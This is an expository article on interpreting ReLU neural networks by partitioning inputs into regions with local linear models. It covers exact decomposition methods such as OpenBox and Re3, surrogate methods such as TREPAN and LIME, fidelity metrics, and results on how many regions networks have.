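# Explaining neural networks by regions and local linear models

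## What is an explanation by regions and local linear models?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function's outputs match a body of examples. The trained network takes a list of measurements and returns a prediction, but reading its weights one by one reveals almost nothing about why it made that prediction. An explanation by regions and local linear models divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region a linear model, a formula short enough to read, that matches the network's output there exactly or approximately. People want such explanations most when they have to justify a decision. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) names medicine, the courts and banking, where a lender may have a legal duty to explain why it refused a customer credit.

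### Features, coefficients and contributions

A feature is one of the measurements that describe an input. For a house, floor area might be one feature and the presence of a garden another. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's coefficient, and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. Here is an invented one:

$$\text{price} = 50{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \text{area} + 15{,}000 \times \text{garden}$$

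The area is in square metres, and "garden" equals 1 if the house has one and 0 otherwise. In *Interpretation*, Molnar uses the same two features to show how to read a coefficient, which he calls a "weight". It is the change in the prediction when a numerical feature rises by one unit, or when a yes-or-no feature switches from its reference value. So, with the other features held fixed, an extra square metre adds 2,000 to the price and a garden adds 15,000. The scikit-learn documentation contrasts this with plotting one feature against the target, where the other features vary along with it.

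A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. For a house of 100 square metres with a garden, the area contributes 200,000 and the garden 15,000, and adding the intercept of 50,000 gives a price of 265,000. The garden contributes much less than the area even though its coefficient is much larger (15,000 against 2,000). Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, asks whether slopes and an intercept really make it easy to see which terms have the largest effect. Even with two features, this takes some arithmetic. Coefficients also depend on the units, so if the area is measured in square feet, its coefficient drops to about 186, although its contribution is still 200,000.

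That 200,000 is measured against a house of zero square metres, which doesn't exist. A more sensible baseline is, say, a house of 80 square metres without a garden, which costs 210,000 under the formula. Against this baseline, the area contributes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 and the garden 15,000, which add up to the 55,000 difference in price between the two houses. A textbook chapter on Pressbooks similarly recommends centring the numerical features on their means, so that contributions describe the difference from an average case. Deciding whether coefficients or contributions should be called "importance" is harder than computing them.

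### How a ReLU unit creates regions

In a single linear model of house prices, an extra square metre adds the same amount to the price of a cottage as to the price of a mansion. Neural networks avoid this restriction with simple nonlinear units. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs z, and when z is negative, it is "off" and outputs zero.

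Take a network with one input, the area, and one ReLU unit:

$$\text{price} = 150{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \max(0,\ \text{area} - 50)$$

Below 50 square metres the unit is off, and every house costs 150,000. Above 50 it is on, and multiplying out the bracket gives 50,000 + 2,000 × area. So one unit has produced two regions with slopes of 0 and 2,000, and the two formulas agree at the boundary, where both give 150,000. Now subtract 1,200 × max(0, area − 120), the work of a second unit, and a third region appears:

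| Area (m²) | First unit | Second unit | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | off | off | 150,000 |
| 50 to 120 | on | off | 50,000 + 2,000 × area |
| above 120 | on | on | 194,000 + 800 × area |

Each row has its own activation pattern, the list of which units are on and off. The fourth combination, with the first unit off and the second on, never occurs because no house is both smaller than 50 square metres and larger than 120.

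With more features, the boundary points become lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and later layers divide the pieces that earlier layers made. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) works through a toy network with two inputs and six ReLU units, which has 22 regions. It also states the general result that the regions of a ReLU network are flat-sided and convex (without dents), do not overlap, and together cover the whole input space. A set of regions with the last two properties is called a partition.

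### Reading the weights or imitating the outputs

Anyone who has the weights of a ReLU network can in principle write out a table like the one above for it. The result is an exact decomposition, a set of regions and linear models that reproduces the network's output everywhere. This works because once an activation pattern fixes which units are on, the rest of the network's computation is only multiplication and addition, which can be combined into one coefficient per feature and one intercept. Sudjianto and colleagues give closed formulas for both. (For a network that outputs a probability, the linear formula gives the score just before the final conversion to a probability.) The decomposition may have far more regions than anyone could read.

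The other approach is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. To do this, one collects or generates inputs, runs the network on each, and trains the simpler model to predict the network's outputs. The training doesn't use the true labels, such as the prices at which the houses actually sold. This approach works for any network, ReLU or not, and doesn't require access to the weights.

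Training a surrogate also has an advantage over ordinary training, because the network can label new examples. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. A decision tree splits its data repeatedly, so the lower splits normally rest on very few examples. TREPAN can generate new inputs and query the network about them, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing any split. Its leaves hold only a class, such as "ill" or "healthy". Herbinger and Dandl's *Leveraging Model-Based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* studies trees that hold a small model in each leaf, built as a sum of separate feature effects, which brings the surrogate close to regions with local linear models.

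Some methods fall between the routes. *Opening the Neural Network Black Box* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) presents REFANN, which computes regions and coefficients from the weights of networks whose units use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve. REFANN replaces each curve with three straight pieces, so the resulting formulas are exact for the altered network but approximate for the original.

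### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the network's outputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match the true labels. Write f(x) for the network's output, g(x) for the surrogate's, and y for the true value. When the output is a number, the usual measure of fidelity is R² against the network,

$$R^2_{\text{fidelity}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

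where $\bar f$ is the average of the network's outputs over the test inputs. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always answering $\bar f$. Replace f with y throughout and the same formula measures accuracy.

Suppose a network predicts prices of 200, 250 and 300 thousand for three houses, a surrogate predicts 210, 250 and 290, and the houses sell for 260, 190 and 300. The fidelity R², which compares the surrogate with the network, is 1 − 200/5,000 = 0.96. Against the sale prices, the surrogate's R² is zero and the network's is negative. The surrogate therefore matches the network closely, even though the network predicts the sale prices worse than their mean would.

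For classification, fidelity is the rate of agreement, the share of test inputs to which surrogate and network give the same class:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\right], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Craven and Shavlik define the two in just this way and report both for TREPAN on four data sets:

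| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In the promoter row, unlike the others, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was supposed to explain. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test examples, and the reverse on nearly 9%. The tree is only three points less accurate than the network, but it gets the network's prediction wrong on one example in seven.

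Fidelity is sometimes called "accuracy". In a GitHub discussion in February 2022, a developer quoted the function that one software library uses to measure how well a surrogate replicates its "teacher" model. For classification, the function returns fidelity under the name "accuracy". Published results can also leave fidelity out. Setiono and colleagues tested REFANN on data about computer processors and reported root-mean-square errors against the measured performance of 15.82 for the pruned network, 21.52 for the extracted rules and 42.54 for ordinary linear regression. All three numbers measure accuracy, on only 21 test cases. Given these errors, the typical gap between the predictions of the rules and the network could be anything from 5.7 to 37.3.

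Either measure also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, restrict the comparison to points inside a ball around the input whose prediction they are explaining, and call the result local fidelity. A surrogate can match the model well on average over a data set but poorly inside one such ball.

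### What a complete explanation has to supply

To use this kind of explanation, a reader needs to know where each region ends, which coefficients apply inside it, and what to do with an input that falls in several regions or in none.

The processor example from Setiono and colleagues shows the first two compactly. Pruning left the network with a single hidden unit and four features: minimum memory, maximum memory, cache size and maximum number of channels. A threshold on one weighted sum of these features separates two regions. An extra unit of cache adds 0.31 to the predicted performance in the lower region and 1.37 in the upper. The other three coefficients grow by about the same factor, because all four features affect the prediction through the same hidden unit.

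A boundary on a weighted sum of four quantities is hard to picture, so REFANN has an optional step that replaces it with conditions on single features. In an example on the fuel consumption of cars, this step gives eight rules that choose between two linear equations. The rules no longer partition the inputs, because they can overlap and leave some cars uncovered. One rule assigns the first equation to cars from 1976 or earlier that weigh more than 3,574 pounds, and another assigns the second equation to any car with at most 98 horsepower. A 1975 car with 95 horsepower and a weight of 3,600 pounds satisfies both. A 1975 car with 105 horsepower and a weight of 3,500 pounds satisfies none of the eight, so it gets its equation from a default rule at the end of the list.

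Overlapping regions need either a priority rule, which is an ordering that decides which local linear model applies, or a gate. A gate is a function that either assigns each input to a region or weights the regions' models so that the prediction can blend several. An exact decomposition needs neither, because every input has exactly one activation pattern.

### From rule extraction to LIME

Researchers were already turning trained networks into readable rules in the early 1990s. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules that a domain expert could follow from networks that had started out from rule-based knowledge. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted if-then rules by a technique he called validity interval analysis. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed this work in *Survey and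 critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). TREPAN dates from the same years. Most of these methods dealt with classification, and in 2000 Setiono and colleagues presented their method, which attached linear equations to regions, as filling a gap for networks with numerical outputs.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dropped the idea of describing the whole network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction at a time. For a text classifier the procedure starts from the document in question and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of its words removed. It runs the classifier on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it picks a handful of words and fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f by minimising

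$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here x is the original document, z an altered copy, z′ the list of words that remain in it, D a distance and σ a width that sets how quickly the weights fall off. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one demonstration, the classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's coefficients highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy alone.

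Because LIME fits a new linear model around every input, it yields no shared regions. Two similar documents get separate sets of coefficients, and LIME doesn't specify where one set stops applying and the other begins. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random sampling also adds some uncertainty. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six methods of this family and found no consensus on what "local" means. For data in tables, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues say LIME samples around the input, while Laugel and colleagues say it samples from the overall distribution of the data, wherever the input lies.

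Recent work has returned to regions that many inputs share. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) trains a wide, shallow network to imitate a deep one, groups inputs by which of the shallow network's hidden units are on, and fits one linear model per group. A reader can then see which features determine an input's group and which drive the prediction within it.

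## How are exact regions and coefficients read out of a ReLU network?

The house-price network had one input and two units, so a little algebra was enough to write out its local linear models. The same algebra, written with matrices, works for a ReLU network of any size. The method is to take an input, note which units it turns on, and multiply the layers together with every unit held fixed on or off.

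### Multiplying through the masks

Write h for the list of numbers that a hidden layer receives, W for the layer's weights, with one row per unit, and b for its constants. The units' weighted sums are then Wh + b, and ReLU in effect multiplies each of them by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it isn't. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D that is zero everywhere else, and the layer becomes

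$$\text{ReLU}(Wh + b) = D\,(Wh + b)$$

The matrix D is the layer's mask. It changes from input to input, but all inputs with the same activation pattern have the same masks, so among those inputs the masks are constants. A network with two hidden layers then computes

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$f(x) = Ax + c, \qquad A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad c = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3$$

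A holds the region's coefficients, and c holds its intercept. If the network has several outputs, A has one row for each. Each additional hidden layer adds one mask and one weight matrix to the product. Sudjianto and colleagues call the procedure "unwrapping".

Here is a network small enough to work through completely, with two features that both lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$$

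Call the two hidden units the sum unit and the difference unit. In matrix form,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = 0.5$$

When both units are on, the mask changes nothing. The coefficients are W₂W₁ = (2 − 1, 2 + 1) = (1, 3), and the intercept is 2 × (−1) + 0.5 = −1.5. When the difference unit is off, its row drops out of the product and the coefficients become (2, 2). The four possible masks give four local linear models:

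| Sum unit | Difference unit | Region | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 |
| on | off | top triangle | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 |
| off | off | left triangle | 0.5 |

The regions are triangles because the units switch along the diagonals of the unit square, the sum unit along x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the difference unit along x₁ = x₂.

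At the point (0.9, 0.4), the sum unit outputs 0.3 and the difference unit outputs 0.5, so the network's output is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6. Both units are on, so the point is in the right triangle, and the formula for that region also gives 0.9 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.6.

Even in this tiny network, the coefficient of x₁ can be 1, 2, −1 or 0, so the effect of x₁ is defined only within a particular region.

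### The inequalities that bound a region

A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the features exceeds some threshold, which is a linear inequality. This is also true of deeper units once the earlier masks are fixed, because each deeper unit then receives linear functions of the features, and a weighted sum of linear functions is linear. So a network with N hidden units gives N linear inequalities per activation pattern. Each of them keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, the counterpart of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions. (Some of these polytopes extend to infinity.)

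Describing the inputs that a classifier assigns to the same class for the same reason requires a few more inequalities. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) adds one for every other class, which requires the predicted class to score higher than that class. The paper presents the resulting list of inequalities as the answer to "why did the network choose this?"

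Most such lists contain redundant inequalities. The right triangle has six, two from the units and four from the sides of the square, but it needs only three, one for each side. To test whether x₁ ≥ 0 is needed, we leave it out and find the smallest x₁ that the other five allow. This is a linear program, which means minimising or maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The minimum is 0.5, so x₁ ≥ 0 is redundant. The inequality x₁ ≤ 1 has to stay, because x₁ could grow forever without it. The test also removes x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 1, which leaves the three sides of the triangle.

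Woods and colleagues use this version of the test. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, loosen the inequality slightly instead of dropping it, so the answer can't be infinite, and check whether the solution moves past the old boundary. In either version, redundant inequalities have to be deleted one at a time. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of two identical inequalities, each redundant only while the other remains.

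The remaining inequalities also identify the region's neighbours, since crossing one of them switches exactly one unit. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) instead organise the conditions as a decision tree that tests one unit after another. The tree reproduces the network exactly, but it can be hard to read because each test can involve many features, so they summarise it by feature importance.

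### What a second hidden layer does to the boundaries

The boundary of a first-layer unit runs straight through the whole input space. A second-layer unit's boundary is straight inside each first-layer region and bends where it crosses into another, because one of the unit's inputs switches there between a linear formula and zero.

Suppose the example network gets a second-layer unit that turns on when the outputs of the sum unit and the difference unit add up to more than 0.5. In the right triangle, the two outputs add up to 2x₁ − 1, so the new boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.75. In the top triangle, only the sum unit contributes, so the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. In the bottom triangle, it is x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. In the left triangle, both outputs are zero, so the new unit never turns on. The pieces join into one bent line from (0.5, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0).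 This line cuts three triangles in two and misses the fourth, which makes seven regions.

Each of the seven is still convex, because every cut is straight within the triangle it divides. In an example from Gaines and Bi, the whole bent boundary closes into a ring of six segments, and they note that such a boundary can also be disconnected.

### Coefficients, gradients and probabilities

Inside a region the output is a linear function of the features, so its derivative with respect to a feature is that feature's coefficient. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, which deep-learning libraries compute automatically, so nobody has to write down the masks to get the coefficients at an input. The intercept is the output minus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's value. At (0.9, 0.4) the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (1, 3), so the intercept is 0.6 − 1 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.4 = −1.5.

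The gradient here is exact up to the edge of the region, whereas for most functions it is accurate only for very small changes. Raising x₂ from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the output, as the coefficient predicts. At x₂ = 1 the same formula gives an output of 2.4, but the network outputs 2.3 because the difference unit turns off when x₂ reaches 0.9. The gradient is undefined on the boundary because the coefficients differ on the two sides.

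With classifiers one has to be more careful about which output is linear. The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Within a region, the logits are linear functions of the features but the probabilities are not, so the region's coefficients apply only to the logits. Suppose f is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is always zero. The probability of "yes" is then 0.646 at (0.9, 0.4) and 0.896 at (0.95, 0.9). Both points lie in the right triangle, so x₂ has a coefficient of 3 at both. The slope of the probability with respect to x₂ is this coefficient times p(1 − p), which is 0.69 at the first point and 0.28 at the second.

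Softmax probabilities also stay the same when the same term is added to every logit. Adding 10x₁, for example, changes every logit's coefficient of x₁ but none of the probabilities. For a choice between two classes, it is therefore safer to read the difference between their coefficients, which the shared term doesn't affect.

### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave an early full statement of the exact decomposition in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* and called their method OpenBox. They wanted explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

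The result covers any activation function made of k straight pieces, not only ReLU. Each unit is in one of k states, each with its own slope and constant. (For ReLU the slopes are 1 and 0 and the constants are zero, which gives the mask again.) The theorem states that, in a fixed network, the inputs that produce a given combination of unit states form a convex polytope. The proof goes layer by layer. With the states fixed, each unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the input. A unit is in a given state exactly when this sum lies in a certain interval, which gives two linear inequalities, one for each end. N hidden units therefore give 2N inequalities, though a ReLU unit needs only one, because each of its intervals has a single finite end. All inputs in the polytope share one linear classifier, followed by softmax.

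The algorithm runs through the training examples instead of listing every polytope. It finds the activation pattern of each example and, when the pattern is new, stores the local linear model and the inequalities that define its region. If a later input falls outside all the stored regions, the same calculation adds another. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Chu and colleagues then remove redundant inequalities. The coefficients of the local linear model explain the class, and those of the remaining boundaries explain why the input belongs to the region.

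They tested OpenBox against LIME on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. Both took 784 pixels as input and had hidden layers of eight and two units, and each was trained on 8,000 images. LIME could not process all the test images in 24 hours, so the comparison used 600 from each pair of classes.

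The exactness test compared each method's predictions with the network's. OpenBox matched the network on every image. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for boots and bags and very far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell below 0 or above 1. The theorem guarantees OpenBox's perfect match, so the result mainly confirms that the code is right. LIME was also at a disadvantage because it fitted a linear function directly to the probabilities, while OpenBox kept the softmax.

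To measure consistency, Chu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each image's coefficients and those of its nearest neighbour, which is 1 when the two sets point in the same direction. With OpenBox it was exactly 1 for about half of the images, and LIME's similarities were much lower overall. Similarities of exactly 1 occur mostly because both neighbours lie in the same region. Nothing in the method keeps coefficients similar across a boundary. In the four-triangle network, two points very close together on either side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 can have coefficients of (1, 3) and (−1, 1), a cosine similarity of 0.45, even though the network's outputs at the two points are almost equal. So I would call OpenBox consistent within regions, as Chu and colleagues do in their more careful statements.

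A further experiment is more informative because its outcome doesn't follow from the theorem. It set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. For both pairs of classes, zeroing the pixels OpenBox picked changed the probability more and flipped more labels than zeroing the ones LIME picked. OpenBox's advantage was larger for boots and bags, where nearly all of the network's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so LIME had little slope to detect.

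### Sparse and non-negative weights

Exact coefficients can still be a mess. For coats and pullovers, the 784 coefficients formed a cluttered picture that was hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues therefore trained new networks under constraints that push the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. These are their accuracies on the true labels of the test images:

| Model | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
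|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 77.6% or 98.9% | 69.8% or 79.1% |
| Network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Network, constrained | 99.9% | 86.7% |

(The constrained regression has two figures because its result depends on which class counts as positive.) The constraints made logistic regression perform worse but barely affected the network's performance. The coefficients became much easier to read and now highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, though this was judged by eye and not tested on users. Training with the constraints also produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

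The constrained networks were nearly linear. For boots and bags, one region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, and for coats and pullovers, one region contained 7,874. In that second region, the local linear model classified 89.4% of the images correctly, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression on the full training set. Chu and colleagues explain this as "divide and conquer", in which the network puts a few difficult images in other regions so that a linear model can separate the rest.

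The 126 images set aside are too few to explain most of the gap. Even if logistic regression had got all of them wrong, its accuracy on the other 7,874 would be only 86.1%. The region's linear model would get at least 88.0% right on all 8,000 images. A better linear classifier than the logistic regression was therefore available, and most of the gap has to do with how that baseline was fitted.

### ReLU Region Reasoning

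*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), which applies the mask calculation to one input at a time. Re3 runs the network on the input, records the masks, and multiplies through the layers to get the coefficients and intercept for every logit. It then converts the features' contributions to the logits into contributions to the probability, averages these over the test set to rank the features, and groups the test inputs by region.

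OpenBox stores only the regions that the data fall in, although Barua and colleagues list it as a method that has to enumerate all regions, which they say makes it computationally demanding. Its formula for a single input is the same as the one in their method, Re3, which adds the conversion to probabilities and a set of measurements on the regions.

The conversion multiplies the logit contributions by the softmax Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each probability with respect to each logit:

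$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = p_k\left(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - p_j\right)$$

The resulting probability contributions are not exact, though Barua and colleagues describe them that way. The derivatives are exact, but they give the slope of the probability at one point, while a contribution covers the whole distance from zero to the feature's value. In the yes-or-no example at (0.95, 0.9), the logit contributions are 0.95 from x₁ and 2.70 from x₂, which together with the intercept of −1.50 make a logit of 2.15. Multiplying all three by p(1 − p) = 0.093 gives 0.089, 0.252 and −0.140, a total of 0.20. The probability is 0.896, which is 0.40 higher than the 0.5 that a logit of zero would give, so the three terms account for only about half of the difference.

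The problem gets worse as the network becomes more confident, because p(1 − p) and every probability contribution shrink towards zero. To find how changing a feature affects the probability, it is better to compute the new logits and apply softmax to them, which is exact as long as the input stays in its region.

The experiments used five data sets of 150 to 253,680 examples, covering iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a health survey on diabetes, and spam email. They tested three networks on each data set, with one, two and three small hidden layers. The largest network had hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. Re3 reproduced every network prediction, as expected.

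In the two-layer iris network, the largest region held ten of the thirty test flowers. Nine were of the species virginica, and the model in that region relied on petal length and width. The next largest region held mostly versicolor, and its model relied on sepal length. An average over all flowers would hide this difference.

They also checked whether test inputs land in regions that already contain training data. For the one-layer iris network, all of them did. For the three-layer spam network, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails. A list of regions compiled from training data, as in OpenBox, would be missing nearly half of the regions the test emails fell into, although these could be added as they come up.

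To measure stability, Barua and colleagues explained 15 test inputs per data set 50 times with different random seeds, using the three-layer networks. They included SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. The table gives the rank correlation of the features between runs, where 1 means the same order every time:

| Data set | LIME | SHAP | Re3 |
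|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.677 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Seeds | 0.671 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Phone motion | 0.669 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Spam | 0.094 | 0.508 | 1.000 |

Re3 has no random step, so repeated runs on the same network and input give the same result. On the spam data, which has 57 features, two runs of LIME on the same email produced almost unrelated rankings of the features. These comparisons don't measure how much the coefficients would change if someone retrained the network from a new starting point.

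Re3's overall feature rankings mostly resembled those of LIME and SHAP. On the iris data, the rank correlations were all 1.00 except with LIME on the two-layer network, where two neighbouring features out of four swapped places, giving 0.80. On the spam data, they were between 0.48 and 0.61 with LIME and between 0.79 and 0.85 with SHAP. Barua and colleagues take the agreement as support for Re3. I find it weak support, because Re3 is already exact about the network, so agreement with approximations adds little, and LIME's spam rankings are barely consistent with one another. Monke and colleagues, who also compute importance from the exact linear models, report that the common methods give different results from theirs, increasingly so in more complex cases.

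### How far an explanation reaches

Because the coefficients hold only inside a region, it helps to know how far an input can move before it leaves. Barua and colleagues estimate this distance by dividing the absolute value of each unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector and taking the smallest result over all units. For the iris flowers, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the median distance was 0.145 in the two-layer network and 0.109 in the three-layer one. Changes had to stay below 0.032 and 0.012 respectively to keep 90% of the flowers in their regions.

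The formula is correct for first-layer units, but for deeper units, as written, it measures distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs instead of the input space. For example, at (0.9, 0.4), the weighted sum of the second-layer unit added to the example network is 0.3 above the threshold. The unit's weights are (1, 1), so the formula gives a distance of 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21. The actual boundary is the line x₁ = 0.75, only 0.15 away, so lowering x₁ by 0.2 would leave the region even though the formula implies it wouldn't. Dividing instead by the length of the unit's coefficient vector on the input features, here (2, 0), gives the correct distance. The mask calculation already supplies these coefficients.

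Barua and colleagues also tried Re3 on images of handwritten digits and clothing. When the network took raw pixels, almost every digit image had its own region. They then used a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to turn each picture into 128 learned features, and applied Re3 only to the layers after it. This cut the number of regions for digits by at least half. The coefficients are still exact, but they apply to 128 unnamed features, and a reader would need another explanation to learn what those features respond to.

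## What happens to the exact regions as networks grow?

A spam filter with only 28 hidden units divided its test emails among 507 regions. Each region has an exact linear model, but 507 models with 57 coefficients each are too many for a person to read. The number of regions in a larger network depends on its width, its depth and the number of features, and on whether one counts every region that exists or only those that contain data.

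### The largest possible number

With a single hidden layer, each unit cuts the input space along one flat boundary. If the boundaries have no special alignment (no two are parallel, for example), there is a classical formula for the number of regions, which Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, apply to networks with m units and n features:

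$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

For two units, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3 regions with one feature, as in the house-price network, and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 with two features, as in the four-triangle network. When m is no larger than n, the sum equals 2^m, so every activation pattern occurs. When m is much larger than n, the sum is roughly mⁿ/n!.

Extra layers can do much better than this by folding the input. Take one feature between 0 and 1 and the two-unit layer

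$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The output of a two-unit layer can rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. Feeding that output into a second copy of the layer gives a result that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies contain 40 units and produce 2²⁰ pieces, over a million, whereas 40 units in a single layer produce at most 41.

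In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues constructed deep networks whose regions multiply like this for any number of features. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates their result that such a network has p^(n(L−1)) regions, where L is the depth and p grows in proportion to the width. So the count is polynomial in width and exponential in depth. This is a lower bound on the maximum, because some network of a given shape has at least this many regions. Sudjianto and colleagues cite an upper limit of a similar form, on the order of k^(nL) for L hidden layers of k units. Neither result gives the number of regions in an ordinary trained network.

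### Typical numbers

The folding network needs precise weights, because each unit's threshold has to sit exactly where the output of the earlier layers crosses it again and again. Hanin and Rolnick show that networks with random weights rarely do this. They assume that the weights and thresholds follow smooth probability distributions and that the units' gradients stay moderate. Then, for a network with N hidden units in total, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

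$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}$$

when N is at least n, where T is a constant. The depth doesn't appear in the formula.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. A unit adds a boundary each time its weighted sum crosses the unit's threshold. To cross it many times, the sum must either swing over a wide range, so that even a random threshold falls inside many swings, or make small swings around a carefully placed threshold. Standard starting weights produce neither pattern, and both seem hard to learn with gradient-based training.

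Hanin and Rolnick also expect the number of regions over the whole input space to be about what a single layer with N units would have. The small networks from earlier match this exactly. The four-triangle network with one second-layer unit added has three units and seven regions (1 + 3 + 3), and the toy network with six units in two layers has 22 regions (1 + 6 + 15).

To see whether training changes the number of regions, they trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Listing every region in a space of 784 pixels is infeasible, so they counted the ones that cross a plane through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, as predicted for two dimensions, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the training data. They then tried a task where more regions should help, memorising random labels for random points in a plane. For a network with three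 layers of 32 units, the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose with the number of points to memorise, but only by a small factor, and training failed when the task became too hard.

These counts are "surprisingly few" only compared with an exponential maximum. For a digit classifier with 96 units, which has fewer units than features, the theorem's limit per unit of volume is 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸), the number of conceivable activation patterns. Removing depth from the exponent helps little when the number of features remains in it.

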